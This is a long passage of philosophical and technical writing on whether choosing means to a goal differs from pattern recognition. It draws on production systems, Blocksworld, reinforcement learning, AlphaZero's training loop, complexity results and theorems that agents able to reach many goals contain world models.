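Recognition could be enough even when people search and compare alternatives, because each step of the search may be a recognition. Simon describes how this could work with productions, which are if-then rules that carry out an action when their condition matches. A production resembles a stimulus-response link, except that its condition can refer to symbols in memory, including symbols for goals. One production can therefore fire at a crossroads when the goal is the office, and another when the goal is the station. Programmers can build general-purpose languages from productions, and Simon gives OPS5 as an example.

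Three productions are enough to solve the three-block problem, in which C starts on A and the goal is A on B and B on C:

- **Uncover:** if the goal puts one block on another, it is not there yet, and something sits on either of them, store a note that the covered block needs uncovering.
- **Clear away:** if there is a note that a block needs uncovering and a clear block sits on it, move the clear block to the table and erase the note.
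- **Stack:** if the goal puts one block on another, both are clear, and the lower one is already in its final place, move the upper block onto the lower one.

At the start, only "uncover" matches, because C is on A. The note it stores triggers "clear away", which moves C to the table. "Stack" then puts B on C and, after that, A on B. Every step matches a condition to what is on the table or in memory, and none is a separate act of planning. The General Problem Solver works similarly when it looks up an operator for a difference. If planning consists entirely of such steps, it seems to be nothing more than recognition. Margolis describes cognition as "built out of sequences of patterned responses to cues".

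But a sequence of recognitions can do things that no single recognition can. A child who has learned her multiplication tables can recall about 100 products. With a pencil, she can multiply any of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers by recalling one small product at a time and writing down what she needs for later. She hasn't memorized 4,738 times 2,916, but she can work it out because each step uses what she wrote down earlier. In the same way, "clear away" responds to a note that an observer could not find by looking at the blocks.

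The argument also proves too much. If programmers can write any program in productions, then a payroll program consists of recognitions, and so does a chess program that examines millions of positions. Calling these programs recognition uses the term in the wide sense.

The three productions above do not search. Like Gupta and Nau's rule, they rely on thinking done in advance, here by whoever specified that "stack" can fire only when the lower block is in its final place. Without that condition, the system might put A on B as soon as C is on the table, and then need two extra moves. A programmer could instead prevent this mistake by adding productions that try each move on a simulated copy of the blocks and compare the results. Both systems would consist only of productions, but only the second would choose by comparing consequences, so knowing that a system is made of recognitions is not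 enough to tell whether it plans.

Someone who thinks recognition is enough can accept all this and reply that they are still right on the main point, because planning is not a separate faculty. The same mechanism matches conditions to the blocks on the table and to imagined blocks. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks planning needs a special component, and it fits Margolis's picture of new abilities built from old structures. But it does not affect the claim that choosing means to a goal requires working out where actions lead. To do that, a system must also store states that are not in front of it and predict what each action would change. A system could recognize everything relevant and still be unable to do this, like a child who knows her times tables but can't do long multiplication because she has no pencil and can't keep the intermediate results in her head.

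### Intelligence as pattern matching

In *Rethinking Intelligence* (2025), Diau makes a broader claim than Simon, arguing that a single mechanism, matching the present to stored experience, underlies language, causal reasoning, planning and social understanding. He reports no experiment of his own, but cites human biases, expert intuition and the success of language models as evidence.

Diau describes planning as "iterative pattern matching", in which people recall similar episodes, adapt them little by little, and judge progress by similarity to outcomes they know. Judging progress this way can go badly wrong, as it does with the first move of the three-block problem. A planner who remembered a solution to the same problem would avoid the mistake, but that does not help with an unfamiliar one. It is also unclear how the planner knows that an adapted plan will still work. If the planner checks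 what each changed step would lead to, the process includes more than recognition in the narrow sense.

The biases do not settle whether planning is pattern matching either. Diau treats the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, as a sign that it is. But someone who carefully compared several plans using over-optimistic estimates would make the same mistake.

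Diau argues that language models perform well "without explicit rules, goals, or world models". Nobody writes these into the models by hand, but training may have produced something with the same function, and good performance alone can't rule that out.

### Everyday reasoning in people and language models

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios, each with a blank and two possible completions. For example, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader has to say whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. Other questions gave the outcome and asked for the likely cause. The researchers also looked inside some of the models.

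People answered correctly 71 percent of the time. Their accuracy depended on details that should not matter, such as whether the thing to the north was a painting or a city. Gemma-4-12b, the model that best matched the human answers, was right 61 percent of the time, and its results across question types correlated strongly with people's (r = 0.89). Carelessness does not fully explain the human errors. People in a second group tended to make the same mistake when a question they had got wrong was repeated, and some wrote justifications for it.

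To find out what produced the models' human-like answers, Studdiford and Lupyan examined attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another. They replaced each head's activity with its activity on a slightly different prompt. Some prompts changed the relation, and so the correct answer, for example by replacing "north" with "south". Others changed only the content, for example by replacing "painting" with "mountain". This let them rank heads by whether they responded more to relations or to content. When they switched off the content-sensitive heads, the model's answers became much less like people's. Switching off the relation-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random.

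This is good evidence that sensitivity to content makes these models answer like people, but weaker evidence about how people think, since similar errors can have different causes and the researchers could not switch off parts of a human brain. They say their results do not rule out abstract world models in either people or language models. The strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 (90 percent) and GPT-5.2 (87 percent), made fewer mistakes and so resembled people less. The researchers could not inspect the internal mechanisms of these two models.

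Some of the human errors may not be failures to reason about consequences. In one scenario, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, and 79 percent of people correctly said that the coffee gets colder. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1 percent said that it gets colder. People usually turn on a stove to heat stew, so readers may have assumed that Ali wanted to heat it and would move the pot to the stove. If so, they were responding to a familiar pattern, though one that relates means to ends.

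The task also differs from choosing means. Participants had to predict an outcome or identify a cause, which is what a world model is used for. They had no goal to reach and no actions to choose between or put in order. If everyday predictions come from pattern matching, plans that rely on them will inherit their errors. A cook might, for example, leave stew on the table expecting it to get warmer. But she could still compare two ways of heating it by predicting the result of each, even if both predictions came from pattern matching.

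## The case that planning and recognition turn into each other

After a week with the bridge shut, the driver no longer works out her route past the mill. She makes the same turn as she did on the first morning, and it is a good choice for the same reason.

On a third view, planning and recognition are two ways of getting the same answer, and they differ in when the work happens. A planner spends time and effort at the moment of choice, while a recogniser spent them earlier, in practice or training. Planning also relies on recognition when a planner cannot follow every possibility to its end, because the planner then has to stop somewhere and judge from practice how good the situation looks.

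Reinforcement learning is a good place to examine this view, because there both ways of choosing can start from one equation.

### One equation, two uses

In its simplest form, the equation is:

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γV(s′)]

Here s is the current state, such as standing at a junction, and a is an action available there. The action brings an immediate reward r(s, a) and leads to the state s′. The discount γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step later counts for nine tenths as much. "Max over a" means taking the action that makes the bracket largest. V(s), the value of the state, is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from s onwards. If an action can lead to several states, the average of V over those states replaces V(s′).

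The quantity in brackets is Q(s, a), the number that deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate. A model-free agent stores an estimate of Q for each action, corrects it after each experience and picks the action with the highest estimate. It does not need to predict s′. A model-based agent uses a world model to predict r(s, a) and s′, and calculates the Q values when it has to choose.

Suppose two corridors lead from a junction to the same food, one two steps long and the other four. The step onto the food earns a reward of 1, every other step earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Entering the short corridor is worth 0.9, because the reward comes one step later. Entering the long one is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, because the reward comes three steps later. Once trained, both kinds of agent take the short corridor.

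Now a wall blocks the short corridor just before the food. An agent that reaches the wall gets nothing, and the experimenter carries it back to the junction for its next trip. After each step, the model-free agent moves that step's stored value halfway towards the reward plus 0.9 times the stored value of the place it has reached. On the first trip, the value of the last step falls from 1 to 0.5, but the value of entering the corridor stays at 0.9 because the agent updated it before reaching the wall. On the second trip, the value of entering falls to 0.675, below the long corridor's 0.729, so the agent takes the long corridor on the third trip. If it moved its values only a tenth of the way each time, it would make nine trips down the blocked corridor instead of two.

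When the agent with a map meets the wall, it deletes one connection from its map. It recalculates, finds that the short corridor is now worth nothing, and takes the long one on its next trip. But it has to calculate every time it chooses. This is trivial with six steps to consider, but no agent could work through the whole of Go, which has 10^170 legal positions according to *Insightful artificial intelligence* (Halina, 2021).

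An agent can combine planning with stored values. The agent with the map could simulate trips overnight and use the results to correct a set of stored values. In the morning it would choose the long corridor just by looking up two numbers. An agent could also look two steps ahead on its map and then use a stored value for the place it reaches. In the equation, r(s, a) and s′ would come from the model and V(s′) from memory. An agent can switch to stored values immediately, after ten steps or only at the goal, so there are many intermediate cases between purely model-free and purely model-based choice.

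### Between a value and a map

One of these intermediate cases is the successor representation. For each action, the agent stores how often it can expect to visit each place afterwards if it behaves as usual, with later visits discounted. It stores the reward at each place separately. To value an action, it multiplies the expected visits to each place by the reward there and adds up the results:

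Q(s, a) = sum over x of M(s, a, x) × R(x)

M(s, a, x) is the expected discounted number of visits to place x after taking action a in state s, and R(x) is the reward at x. For entering the short corridor, M is 0.9 at the food. For entering the long one, M is 0.729 at the food and 0.9 at the second place along.

Suppose there is no wall, but the experimenter shows the agent a snack worth 0.5 at the second place in the long corridor. The agent changes one reward in its model, and the long corridor is now worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.729 = 1.179. This is more than the short corridor's 0.9, so the agent takes the long corridor on its next trip. A model-free agent would keep taking the short corridor, because its value for the long one changes only when it walks there.

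If the experimenter builds the wall instead, the successor representation has no such advantage. The table still links going into the short corridor to the food, and the agent has to correct that entry trip by trip. If it moves the entry halfway to the correct value on each trip, it wastes two trips, like the model-free agent.

| What the agent stores | A reward appears on a familiar path | A wall blocks a familiar path |
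|---|---|---|
| A value for each action (model-free) | Adapts after more trips | Adapts after more trips |
| Expected visits, with rewards stored separately (successor representation) | Adapts at once | Adapts after more trips |
| A map (model-based) | Adapts at once | Adapts after one observation |

Even when the change is in rewards, the agent adapts immediately only along paths it already takes. If it has always walked past a side room, its table predicts no visits there, so it will ignore food in that room even after seeing it, while an agent with a map would go in.

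So an animal that responds immediately to a changed reward may have no map, which is why experimenters also change the route. The successor representation also makes it harder to say what counts as choosing a means. The agent chooses the long corridor because it expects to find a snack there, but it never works out the steps in between, which its experience has already compressed into a single number.

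### The AlphaZero loop

The successor representation stores the results of experience. AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, also stores the results of planning. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained it on chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It began with a random network and the rules of each game, and learned by playing against itself as follows:

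1. The network receives a position and returns a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v.
2. A search explores the position through 800 simulated continuations. It favours moves that have a high probability, have led to good forecasts so far, or have had few visits.
3. The program turns the number of visits to each move into a new set of probabilities, π, and draws its move from them.
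4. When the game ends, the rules give the result, z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
5. Training adjusts the network so that p comes closer to π and v comes closer to z.
6. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. The search tries the first move, finds a strong reply to it, and finishes with 200, 560 and 40 visits to the three moves. So π, each move's share of the visits, is 25, 70 and 5 percent. Training then raises the network's probability for the second move in this position, and usually in similar ones too. In a later game, the search will start from better probabilities and can use its 800 continuations to make finer distinctions between moves.

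Training does this by reducing a single quantity, called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures the error in the forecast. In the second term, πᵀ log p is the sum of each search probability multiplied by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move. The second term is smallest when p equals π. In the example, it starts at about 1.09 and could fall to 0.75. The last term discourages large values of θ, the network's adjustable numbers, and c sets how strongly.

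The loop can improve a network that starts out random because the rules keep supplying information the network lacks. They determine exactly which position follows each move and who has won when a game ends. The chess network learned in nine hours from 44 million games, which were generated by 5,000 specialised processors. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture could play three different games. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so the learning method carried over from chess to Go, but the knowledge did not.

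*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes this kind of training as an expert, the search, teaching an apprentice, the network. How fast the network improves depends on how much better the search plays and how closely the network can copy it. If the search stopped finding better moves than the network proposes, the network would have nothing more to learn from it. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that each needs the other because a search finds strong actions from one position but learns nothing that applies to other positions, while a network can generalise across them.

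AlphaZero is the clearest example of planning and recognition turning into each other. Its search compares where moves lead, and its network learns to predict the result without searching. Those predictions then guide which moves the next search compares.

### What amortisation keeps and what it loses

Researchers call this amortisation, after the accounting practice of spreading the cost of a purchase over the years of its use. The planner does its lengthy computation during training, and afterwards the network answers in one pass. The network keeps mainly the planner's conclusions about which move to make and roughly how good the position is. It can also judge positions that no search has examined, though this depends on what it has learned. When the developers of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, trained a network to predict results using many positions from the same games, it memorised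 how those games had ended and did poorly on new ones. They fixed this by taking each of 30 million positions from a different game.

The network loses the comparison behind the conclusion. From 60, 30 and 10 percent, nobody can tell which reply made the third move bad. The network also cannot spend longer on a hard position, while a search can run more continuations. The network's estimates contain errors, and Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's search reduces them by averaging over many positions, where errors tend to cancel. Halina adds that AlphaGo's search explores moves outside those its network recommends, which lets the program go beyond its training. The network alone plays strong Go, but it cannot test a move that it wrongly rates as bad.

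Amortised answers also depend on the conditions in which the planner worked them out, and a planner that relies on them shares that limit. Halina mentions Tibetan Go, which gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corners of the board. Human players can usually adapt to a change like this, but AlphaGo cannot. Even if a programmer gave its search the new scoring rule, the search would still rely on the network's forecasts wherever it stopped before the end of the game, and those forecasts would assume the old rule.

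### Buckner and Halina

The philosophers Cameron Buckner and Marta Halina reject a sharp division for a different reason. They write mainly about animals, and they object to sorting behaviour into either association or thinking.

Comparative psychologists have usually credited an animal with cognition only after ruling out an explanation by association. Buckner, in *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition*, argues that this makes sense only if the two exclude each other, and that some recent models fit both descriptions. One models a test in which an animal learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, then chooses between B and D for the first time. The animal has received equal rewards for B and D, so simple association predicts no preference. Psychologists therefore took a preference for B as a sign that the animal had put the five in order and reasoned from that order. But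 Michael Frank and colleagues built a network that prefers B by association. It represents stimuli in combination, so stimuli that appeared together share some of their value. B gains value from A, which always brought a reward, while D gains none from E, which never did.

This model's builders offered it as an alternative to cognition. Buckner thinks it describes, at a lower level, how an animal might carry out a cognitive process, so for him a process can be built from associations and still be cognition. He does distinguish cognition from simpler associative learning, because he thinks cognition is a real kind of process, which scientists identify by a cluster of abilities that tend to occur together. These include responding differently to the same cue in different contexts, stopping a habit when conditions change, and finding a new route when a familiar path is blocked. Some associative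 learning, such as a rat's aversion to a food that once made it sick, lacks most of these abilities.

Buckner (2011), in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and ‘Mere Association’*, recounts the ancient story of Chrysippus' dog, which sniffed two roads at a three-way fork and then immediately took the third. Aristotle denied that animals could reason, so his followers had to credit perception with more and more to explain such behaviour. People who explain every successful choice as recognition similarly risk counting reasoning as part of recognition.

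In *Kinds of Intelligence*, Halina argues against what she calls the Standard View, that intelligent animals try out actions in an inner model of the world while others follow rigid instincts or learned associations. The usual example of rigidity is a digger wasp that leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she checks inside. In the popular account, the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket away 40 times, and each time the wasp brought it back and checked again. But Fabre had also reported that some wasps did not repeat the check, and later observers saw wasps adapt after a few trials.

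Human behaviour also blurs the division between planning and recognition. In the trap-tube task, a participant has to get a reward out of a transparent tube without letting it fall into a trap. Adults presumably know that unsupported objects fall, yet Halina reports that their performance looks more like following a learned rule than reasoning about causes. She suggests that relying on the rule may even be smarter than working out the causes. In her view, flexible behaviour comes from inborn tendencies, associations and other abilities that depend on one another.

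This is a good argument against inferring a mechanism from how flexible an animal is, but a weaker argument that the mechanisms are the same. Someone who knows that objects fall but follows a rule has two ways to solve the task, and an experimenter could distinguish them by changing the tube so that the rule fails. Halina's own account of AlphaGo relies on such a difference. She compares its search to an animal imagining possible actions, and distinguishes that search from what the networks learned in training.

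### Whether training removes the achievement or moves it

Someone who thinks choosing means to a goal is a separate ability from pattern recognition can accept all of this about amortisation and still ask where the stored answers came from. In AlphaZero, they came from searches that compared where moves lead, at 800 continuations a move. The network can answer quickly because those slower searches had already chosen the means. Similarly, an agent can follow Gupta and Nau's rule for Blocksworld without comparing anything, but only because Gupta and Nau had already proved that it works. On this view, training moves the work of choosing means to an earlier time but doesn't show that it is unnecessary.

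I think this is right about AlphaZero, but it does not cover everything a system can store. The model-free agent in the corridors never planned. It wandered, met rewards and adjusted its numbers. A defender of the objection could call this a search in the world instead of in a model. But then natural selection also counts as a search, and the headless frog's wiping movement counts as the result of means selection, although nothing ever chose the movement expecting it to remove acid. A stored answer shows that something, possibly a planner, tested actions by their results.

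Suppose an engineer copies AlphaZero's network to another computer without the search program. The copy assigns the same probabilities to moves as the original, though it has never been used in a search. Its moves are good because the network was trained to imitate a search, but we can't tell from this how the copy chooses them. It may only be matching positions to those it was trained on. Or the network may have learned to carry out a short search in its layers, in which case planning has not turned into recognition in the narrow sense.

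Buckner describes a partial parallel in the brain. The medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus, seem to help organise new cognitive skills that later depend on other regions. A patient known as H.M., who had severe damage there, still enjoyed crossword puzzles, which he had learned to do before the damage, but had difficulty learning new skills. Buckner is not discussing planning, but the case shows how a skill can outlast the system that helped to build it. Similarly, the copied network would keep what it learned from the search, although it would play ordinary chess less well than the network and the search together. If the rules changed, it would have no search from which to learn better moves.

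## What can be proved about acting well without search

If training could compress every useful answer into a network, as it did with the results of AlphaZero's searches, an agent would not need to search when choosing, and recognition would be enough in principle. Computer scientists have proved several results about how far such compression can go and what a successful agent must have stored.

### A complete table of answers

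The crudest way to act without search is to store the right move for every problem. For Blocksworld, the size of such a table follows from a short calculation. There are n! ways to line up n blocks, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Cutting the line at k − 1 of its n − 1 gaps gives k towers. The order of the towers on the table does not matter, so this counts each arrangement k! times. The number of arrangements is therefore:

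N(n) = sum over k from 1 to n of C(n − 1, k − 1) × n! / k!

Here C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the gaps. Three blocks have 13 arrangements: 6 with one tower, 6 with two and 1 with three. Ten blocks have 58,941,091. A problem pairs a start with a goal, so ten blocks give about 3.5 × 10^15 problems. At one byte per answer, the table would take up about 3.5 million gigabytes. A learner that saw a million new problems every second would need about 110 years to see them all. With 20 blocks there are about 10^41 problems, and no learner could see more than a tiny fraction of them.

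Treating equivalent problems as one shortens the table a little. Swapping the names of two blocks in both the start and the goal, for example, doesn't change the problem in any way that matters. A recogniser that ignores such differences needs only about a billion entries for ten blocks, but it still needs more than 10^22 for 20. A learner has to compress the table much further and still give correct answers to new problems.

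Planning researchers once argued about whether an agent can act well without search. As *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (2000) describes, Schoppers proposed universal plans, which are policies that cover every state. Ginsberg criticised the idea with a counting argument, and Schoppers defended it.

A rough version of such an argument counts universal plans, which assign an action to every possible situation. If n yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are 2^n situations. With two actions available in each, there are 2^(2^n) universal plans. A description b bits long can pick out at most 2^b of them, so most plans need about 2^n bits, as many as the full table. With 100 facts, that is about 10^30 bits.

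This is correct, but most of those plans assign actions to situations haphazardly, whereas a useful plan may be one of the few with a short description. Gupta and Nau's rule for Blocksworld takes a few lines and covers every solvable problem with any number of blocks. It can be so short because it uses knowledge of how the puzzle works, namely that a block never has to move again once it stands in its final place on a finished base.

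### Any plan or the shortest plan

How much an agent must know or compute depends on what counts as an effective choice. If any plan that reaches the goal will do, Blocksworld is easy. Gupta and Nau describe a method even simpler than their rule, in which the agent puts every block on the table and then builds the goal towers from the bottom up. The agent compares no alternatives and moves no block more than twice, and the time needed to write out the plan grows linearly with the size of the problem.

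The method can make many unnecessary moves. Suppose nine of ten blocks already form the tower the goal requires, and the tenth only has to go on top. One move is enough, but an agent that unstacks everything first makes 17. Gupta and Nau's rule avoids this because it leaves finished parts alone. If there are m blocks and q are already in their final positions, the rule needs at most 2(m − q) moves, while any plan needs at least m − q.

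Plans made this way are usually better than the guarantee. Slaney and Thiebaux showed in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world* that several near-optimal methods can run in time proportional to the number of blocks. Their programs handled ten thousand blocks in a second. In their tests, the average plan length was well below twice the shortest possible.

Finding the shortest plan every time is another matter. Suppose the start has two towers, A on B on C, and D on E. The goal is A on E on B, and D on C. A and D are deadlocked, so one of them has to move to the table. If the agent moves A, it can finish in five moves:

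1. A to the table
2. B to the table
3. D onto C
4. E onto B
5. A onto E

If the agent moves D first, it needs six moves, because it still has to move A an extra time afterwards. A is above B now and must end up above B again with E in between, so the agent has to move A aside before putting it in its final position. Moving D clears only one of the two obstructions that moving A clears.

This is easy to see with a few blocks. When many deadlocks overlap, the agent has to find the smallest set of blocks whose extra moves clear all of them. If that set has r blocks, the shortest plan has m − q + r moves. Gupta and Nau proved that finding the shortest plan is hard by showing how to turn a known hard problem into Blocksworld. That problem is to remove as few links as possible from a network of one-way links so that no route leads back to its starting point. A method that always found shortest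 Blocksworld plans quickly could therefore be used to solve this problem quickly too.

Both problems are NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Is there a plan of at most 20 moves?" is such a problem, because anyone can check a proposed plan by carrying it out. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers assume none exists, but nobody has proved this.

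A closely related assumption limits what training can achieve. If a network could give the first move of a shortest plan for every problem, applying it repeatedly would produce the whole plan. Most complexity theorists believe that networks of manageable size cannot do this as the number of blocks grows, however long they train. Search can do it in principle because it can keep running, but the worst problems might take longer than anyone could wait. So if choosing effective means requires finding the shortest plan every time, probably neither a compact network nor a quick search is enough.

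Gupta and Nau also show that the difficulty arises when an action taken for one purpose also helps with others, and different actions help with different ones. Planning researchers had used Blocksworld to study steps that undo each other, but these are not the source of the difficulty. The Sussman anomaly contains no deadlock, and Gupta and Nau's rule finds a shortest plan for any problem without one. An agent that handles the Sussman anomaly has therefore not shown that it can handle the hard part of the puzzle.

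NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, which may be rare. *Blocks World Revisited* (2001) studies how hard and easy problems are distributed and what structure a planner has to exploit to do well. Lipovetzky gives the example of numbered blocks on a table that must form one tower in order. An agent can stack them from the bottom up, yet general-purpose planners search extensively before they find this solution. Extensive search can therefore be a sign that a planner fails to exploit the structure of its problem.

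### When it is hard to tell whether any plan exists

In Blocksworld, an agent can check quickly whether a goal is possible. No quick check is known for planning problems in general. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for problems written in the style of the STRIPS planner. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class. Because PSPACE contains NP, they are at least as hard as any problem in NP, and researchers believe they are harder.

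Part of the difficulty is that even the shortest plan may be too long to write down. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves discs of different sizes between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving a stack of 30 discs takes at least 1,073,741,823 moves. Gupta and Nau note that a version of Blocksworld with blocks of different sizes and limited table space also has problems whose shortest plans are exponentially long.

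A long plan need not involve search, however. A player can solve the Tower of Hanoi by moving the smallest disc one peg in the same direction on every other turn, and making the only legal move with another disc on the turns in between. Bylander's result implies only that, if the usual assumptions hold, no quick rule works for every planning problem. *The Complexity of Planning Revisited* (Bäckström, Chen and colleagues, 2012) reanalyses the restricted kinds of problem that Bylander classified, using parameterised complexity, which measures how difficulty depends on a chosen feature of a problem as well as on its size. An agent may never meet the worst cases if all its problems share a feature that makes them easier.

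### What one pass through a network can compute

Some problems are easy for a computer but still require many steps in order, which matters for networks that answer in one pass. Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each piece of output. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have proved that a circuit of fixed depth can compute anything a transformer computes in one such pass, provided that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input. A longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper, so it can do more work in parallel but no more steps one after another.

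Suppose five cups stand in a row, and the input is a list of swaps. A person can find where each cup ends up by following the swaps one by one. Complexity theorists believe that a circuit of fixed depth cannot do this for lists of every length, but this too is unproved.

Writing down intermediate steps removes the limit. If the network can write the order of the cups after each swap and read it back, each pass only has to carry out one swap. Merrill and Sabharwal proved, under some technical conditions on the network's design, that a transformer can compute anything an ordinary computer can compute quickly if the number of written steps may grow as a fixed power of the input's length. If the number grows only logarithmically, the steps add little to what the transformer can compute. These results show that a suitable network exists, but they don't show that training will find it. Even with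 written steps, a transformer could not find the shortest plan for every Blocksworld problem unless quick methods exist for NP-hard problems or the text may grow faster than any fixed power of the input's length.

The limit on a single pass applies to inputs that grow without end, and real networks may be far from reaching it. To follow Gupta and Nau's rule, for example, a network has to determine whether everything beneath a block is already in place, so it has to trace the tower down to the table. Each layer after the first could double the distance traced. One layer could find the block directly beneath each block, the next could use that to find the block two places down, and the next the block four places down. Eleven layers could then reach a block 1,024 places down. A network with a fixed number of layers will still fail on some towers, but perhaps not on any it is given in practice.

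This limit supports the earlier point about the child who needs a pencil for long multiplication, but it does not separate recognition from search. A network with enough layers could compare a few moves in one pass, and a network can track cups by writing out their order without comparing any options.

### What an agent must know to reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can reach many different goals, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct a world model, even if nobody built one into it.

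"World model" has several meanings, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for anything from models that predict the next state to video generators. For Richens and colleagues, it is an estimate of each transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They assume the following:

- The world has finitely many states, and its transition probabilities never change.
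- The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other.
- The agent chooses its action from the history so far and the goal, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
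- For every goal up to some depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

δ (delta) is the fraction by which the agent's success rate may fall short of the best possible agent's. If the best possible agent would succeed 90 percent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 81 percent of the time. The theorem assumes nothing else about the agent, which may be a planner, a network trained by reward or a lookup table.

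For a maximum depth n greater than 1, the estimate P̂ recovered from the agent's choices satisfies:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an action that works 80 percent of the time, the error is at most about 0.057 if the agent is perfect up to depth 101. If the agent achieves only half the best possible chance of success, the error can rise to 0.08. At depth 10,001, a perfect agent gives an error of at most about 0.006. But for a rare event that happens 1 percent of the time, the bound at depth 101 is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen at all.

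### Reading the model off the agent's choices

The proof works by giving the agent goals that amount to bets. Suppose pushing a sticky door opens it 80 percent of the time, and the door closes again after each push. The experimenter wants to find this probability without looking inside the agent or watching the door. The agent's goal is to do one of two things:

- press the left button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times
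- press the right button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times

A competent agent presses the button for the more likely result. The experimenter needs to see only this first action and repeats the question with different values of k.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | Right |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | Right |
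| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | Left |

The agent switches from right to left at k = 8, so the experimenter estimates the probability as 8/10. More pushes give a finer estimate. An agent with δ = 0.5 might still press the right button at k = 8, since 0.38 is more than half of 0.62, but it could not at k = 9. Its switch gives an estimate of either 0.8 or 0.9. The experimenter recovers the whole model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result.

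Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, then recovered a model from each agent's choices. For goals with a depth setting of 100, the average error in the recovered models fell from 0.156 for the least trained agents to 0.032 for the most trained. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, but the procedure still worked. However, the researchers had built the agents to plan with explicit world models, so the experiment does not test whether an agent built without a model acquires one.

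### Goals that take one step

The result does not hold for goals that the agent must reach immediately after its first action. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent chooses perfectly for all such goals, we may learn nothing from its choices about the size of any transition probability. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If one road gets a driver to the next junction 90 percent of the time and another does so 50 percent of the time, she chooses the first. She would make the same choice if the figures were 60 and 50.

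The proof uses a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probabilities. A store of responses that only ranks actions is therefore enough for one-step goals. For longer goals, ranking single actions may not be enough, because the agent has to compare combinations of chances.

### Randomness, hidden states and partial knowledge

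The original proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the state of the world. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. If an agent chooses at random, the experimenter looks at which button it is more likely to press. This works only if δ is below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin for every bet achieves at least half the best possible chance of success while revealing nothing. The error bound is also larger than for an agent that never chooses at random.

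The extension to hidden states seems paradoxical because it covers a world in which every state looks the same. The agent never knows where it is, yet its choices still reveal how that world works. Cifuentes explains that the bets concern the true states, whether or not the agent can see them. The agent has to choose only its first action intelligently. After that, it can do as well as possible by moving at random, because it will reach the right state eventually and there is no penalty for taking a long time.

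The result could fail if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, because an agent in a world where everything looks the same could then be perfect without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes also notes that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. But he strengthens the result by showing that bets between just two sequences of subgoals are enough, and that they give a smaller error as the depth grows.

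His explanation also weakens Richens and colleagues' conclusion that no model-free path leads to general agents. The goals in the proof require an agent to know the odds, but hardly require it to find a route or put useful actions in order. An agent that follows Gupta and Nau's rule perfectly solves every solvable Blocksworld problem, but it could have no way of responding to such a bet, in which case the theorem does not apply to it.

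Real agents also tend to be good at some things and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* therefore considers an agent that is reliable only on goals that test one particular transition. For δ below one half, it proves a bound on the error for that transition alone. In its test at depth 100, the bound was 0.67 percent, compared with 5.31 percent from the earlier theorem. To certify a transition, though, an examiner needs its true probability or a good estimate of it. Where the agent performs badly, its behaviour may not identify a correct model, because someone could always construct a false model under which the same behaviour would count as competent.

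In one of the paper's experiments, an agent planned routes through a maze with 625 states using an incomplete model. When the researchers put a key and a door where they had certified its knowledge, it took nearly the best route. When they put a pen and paper where certification had failed, it often got stuck in loops. The agent searched in both cases, so search did not make up for a poor model.

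### Containing a model and searching with it

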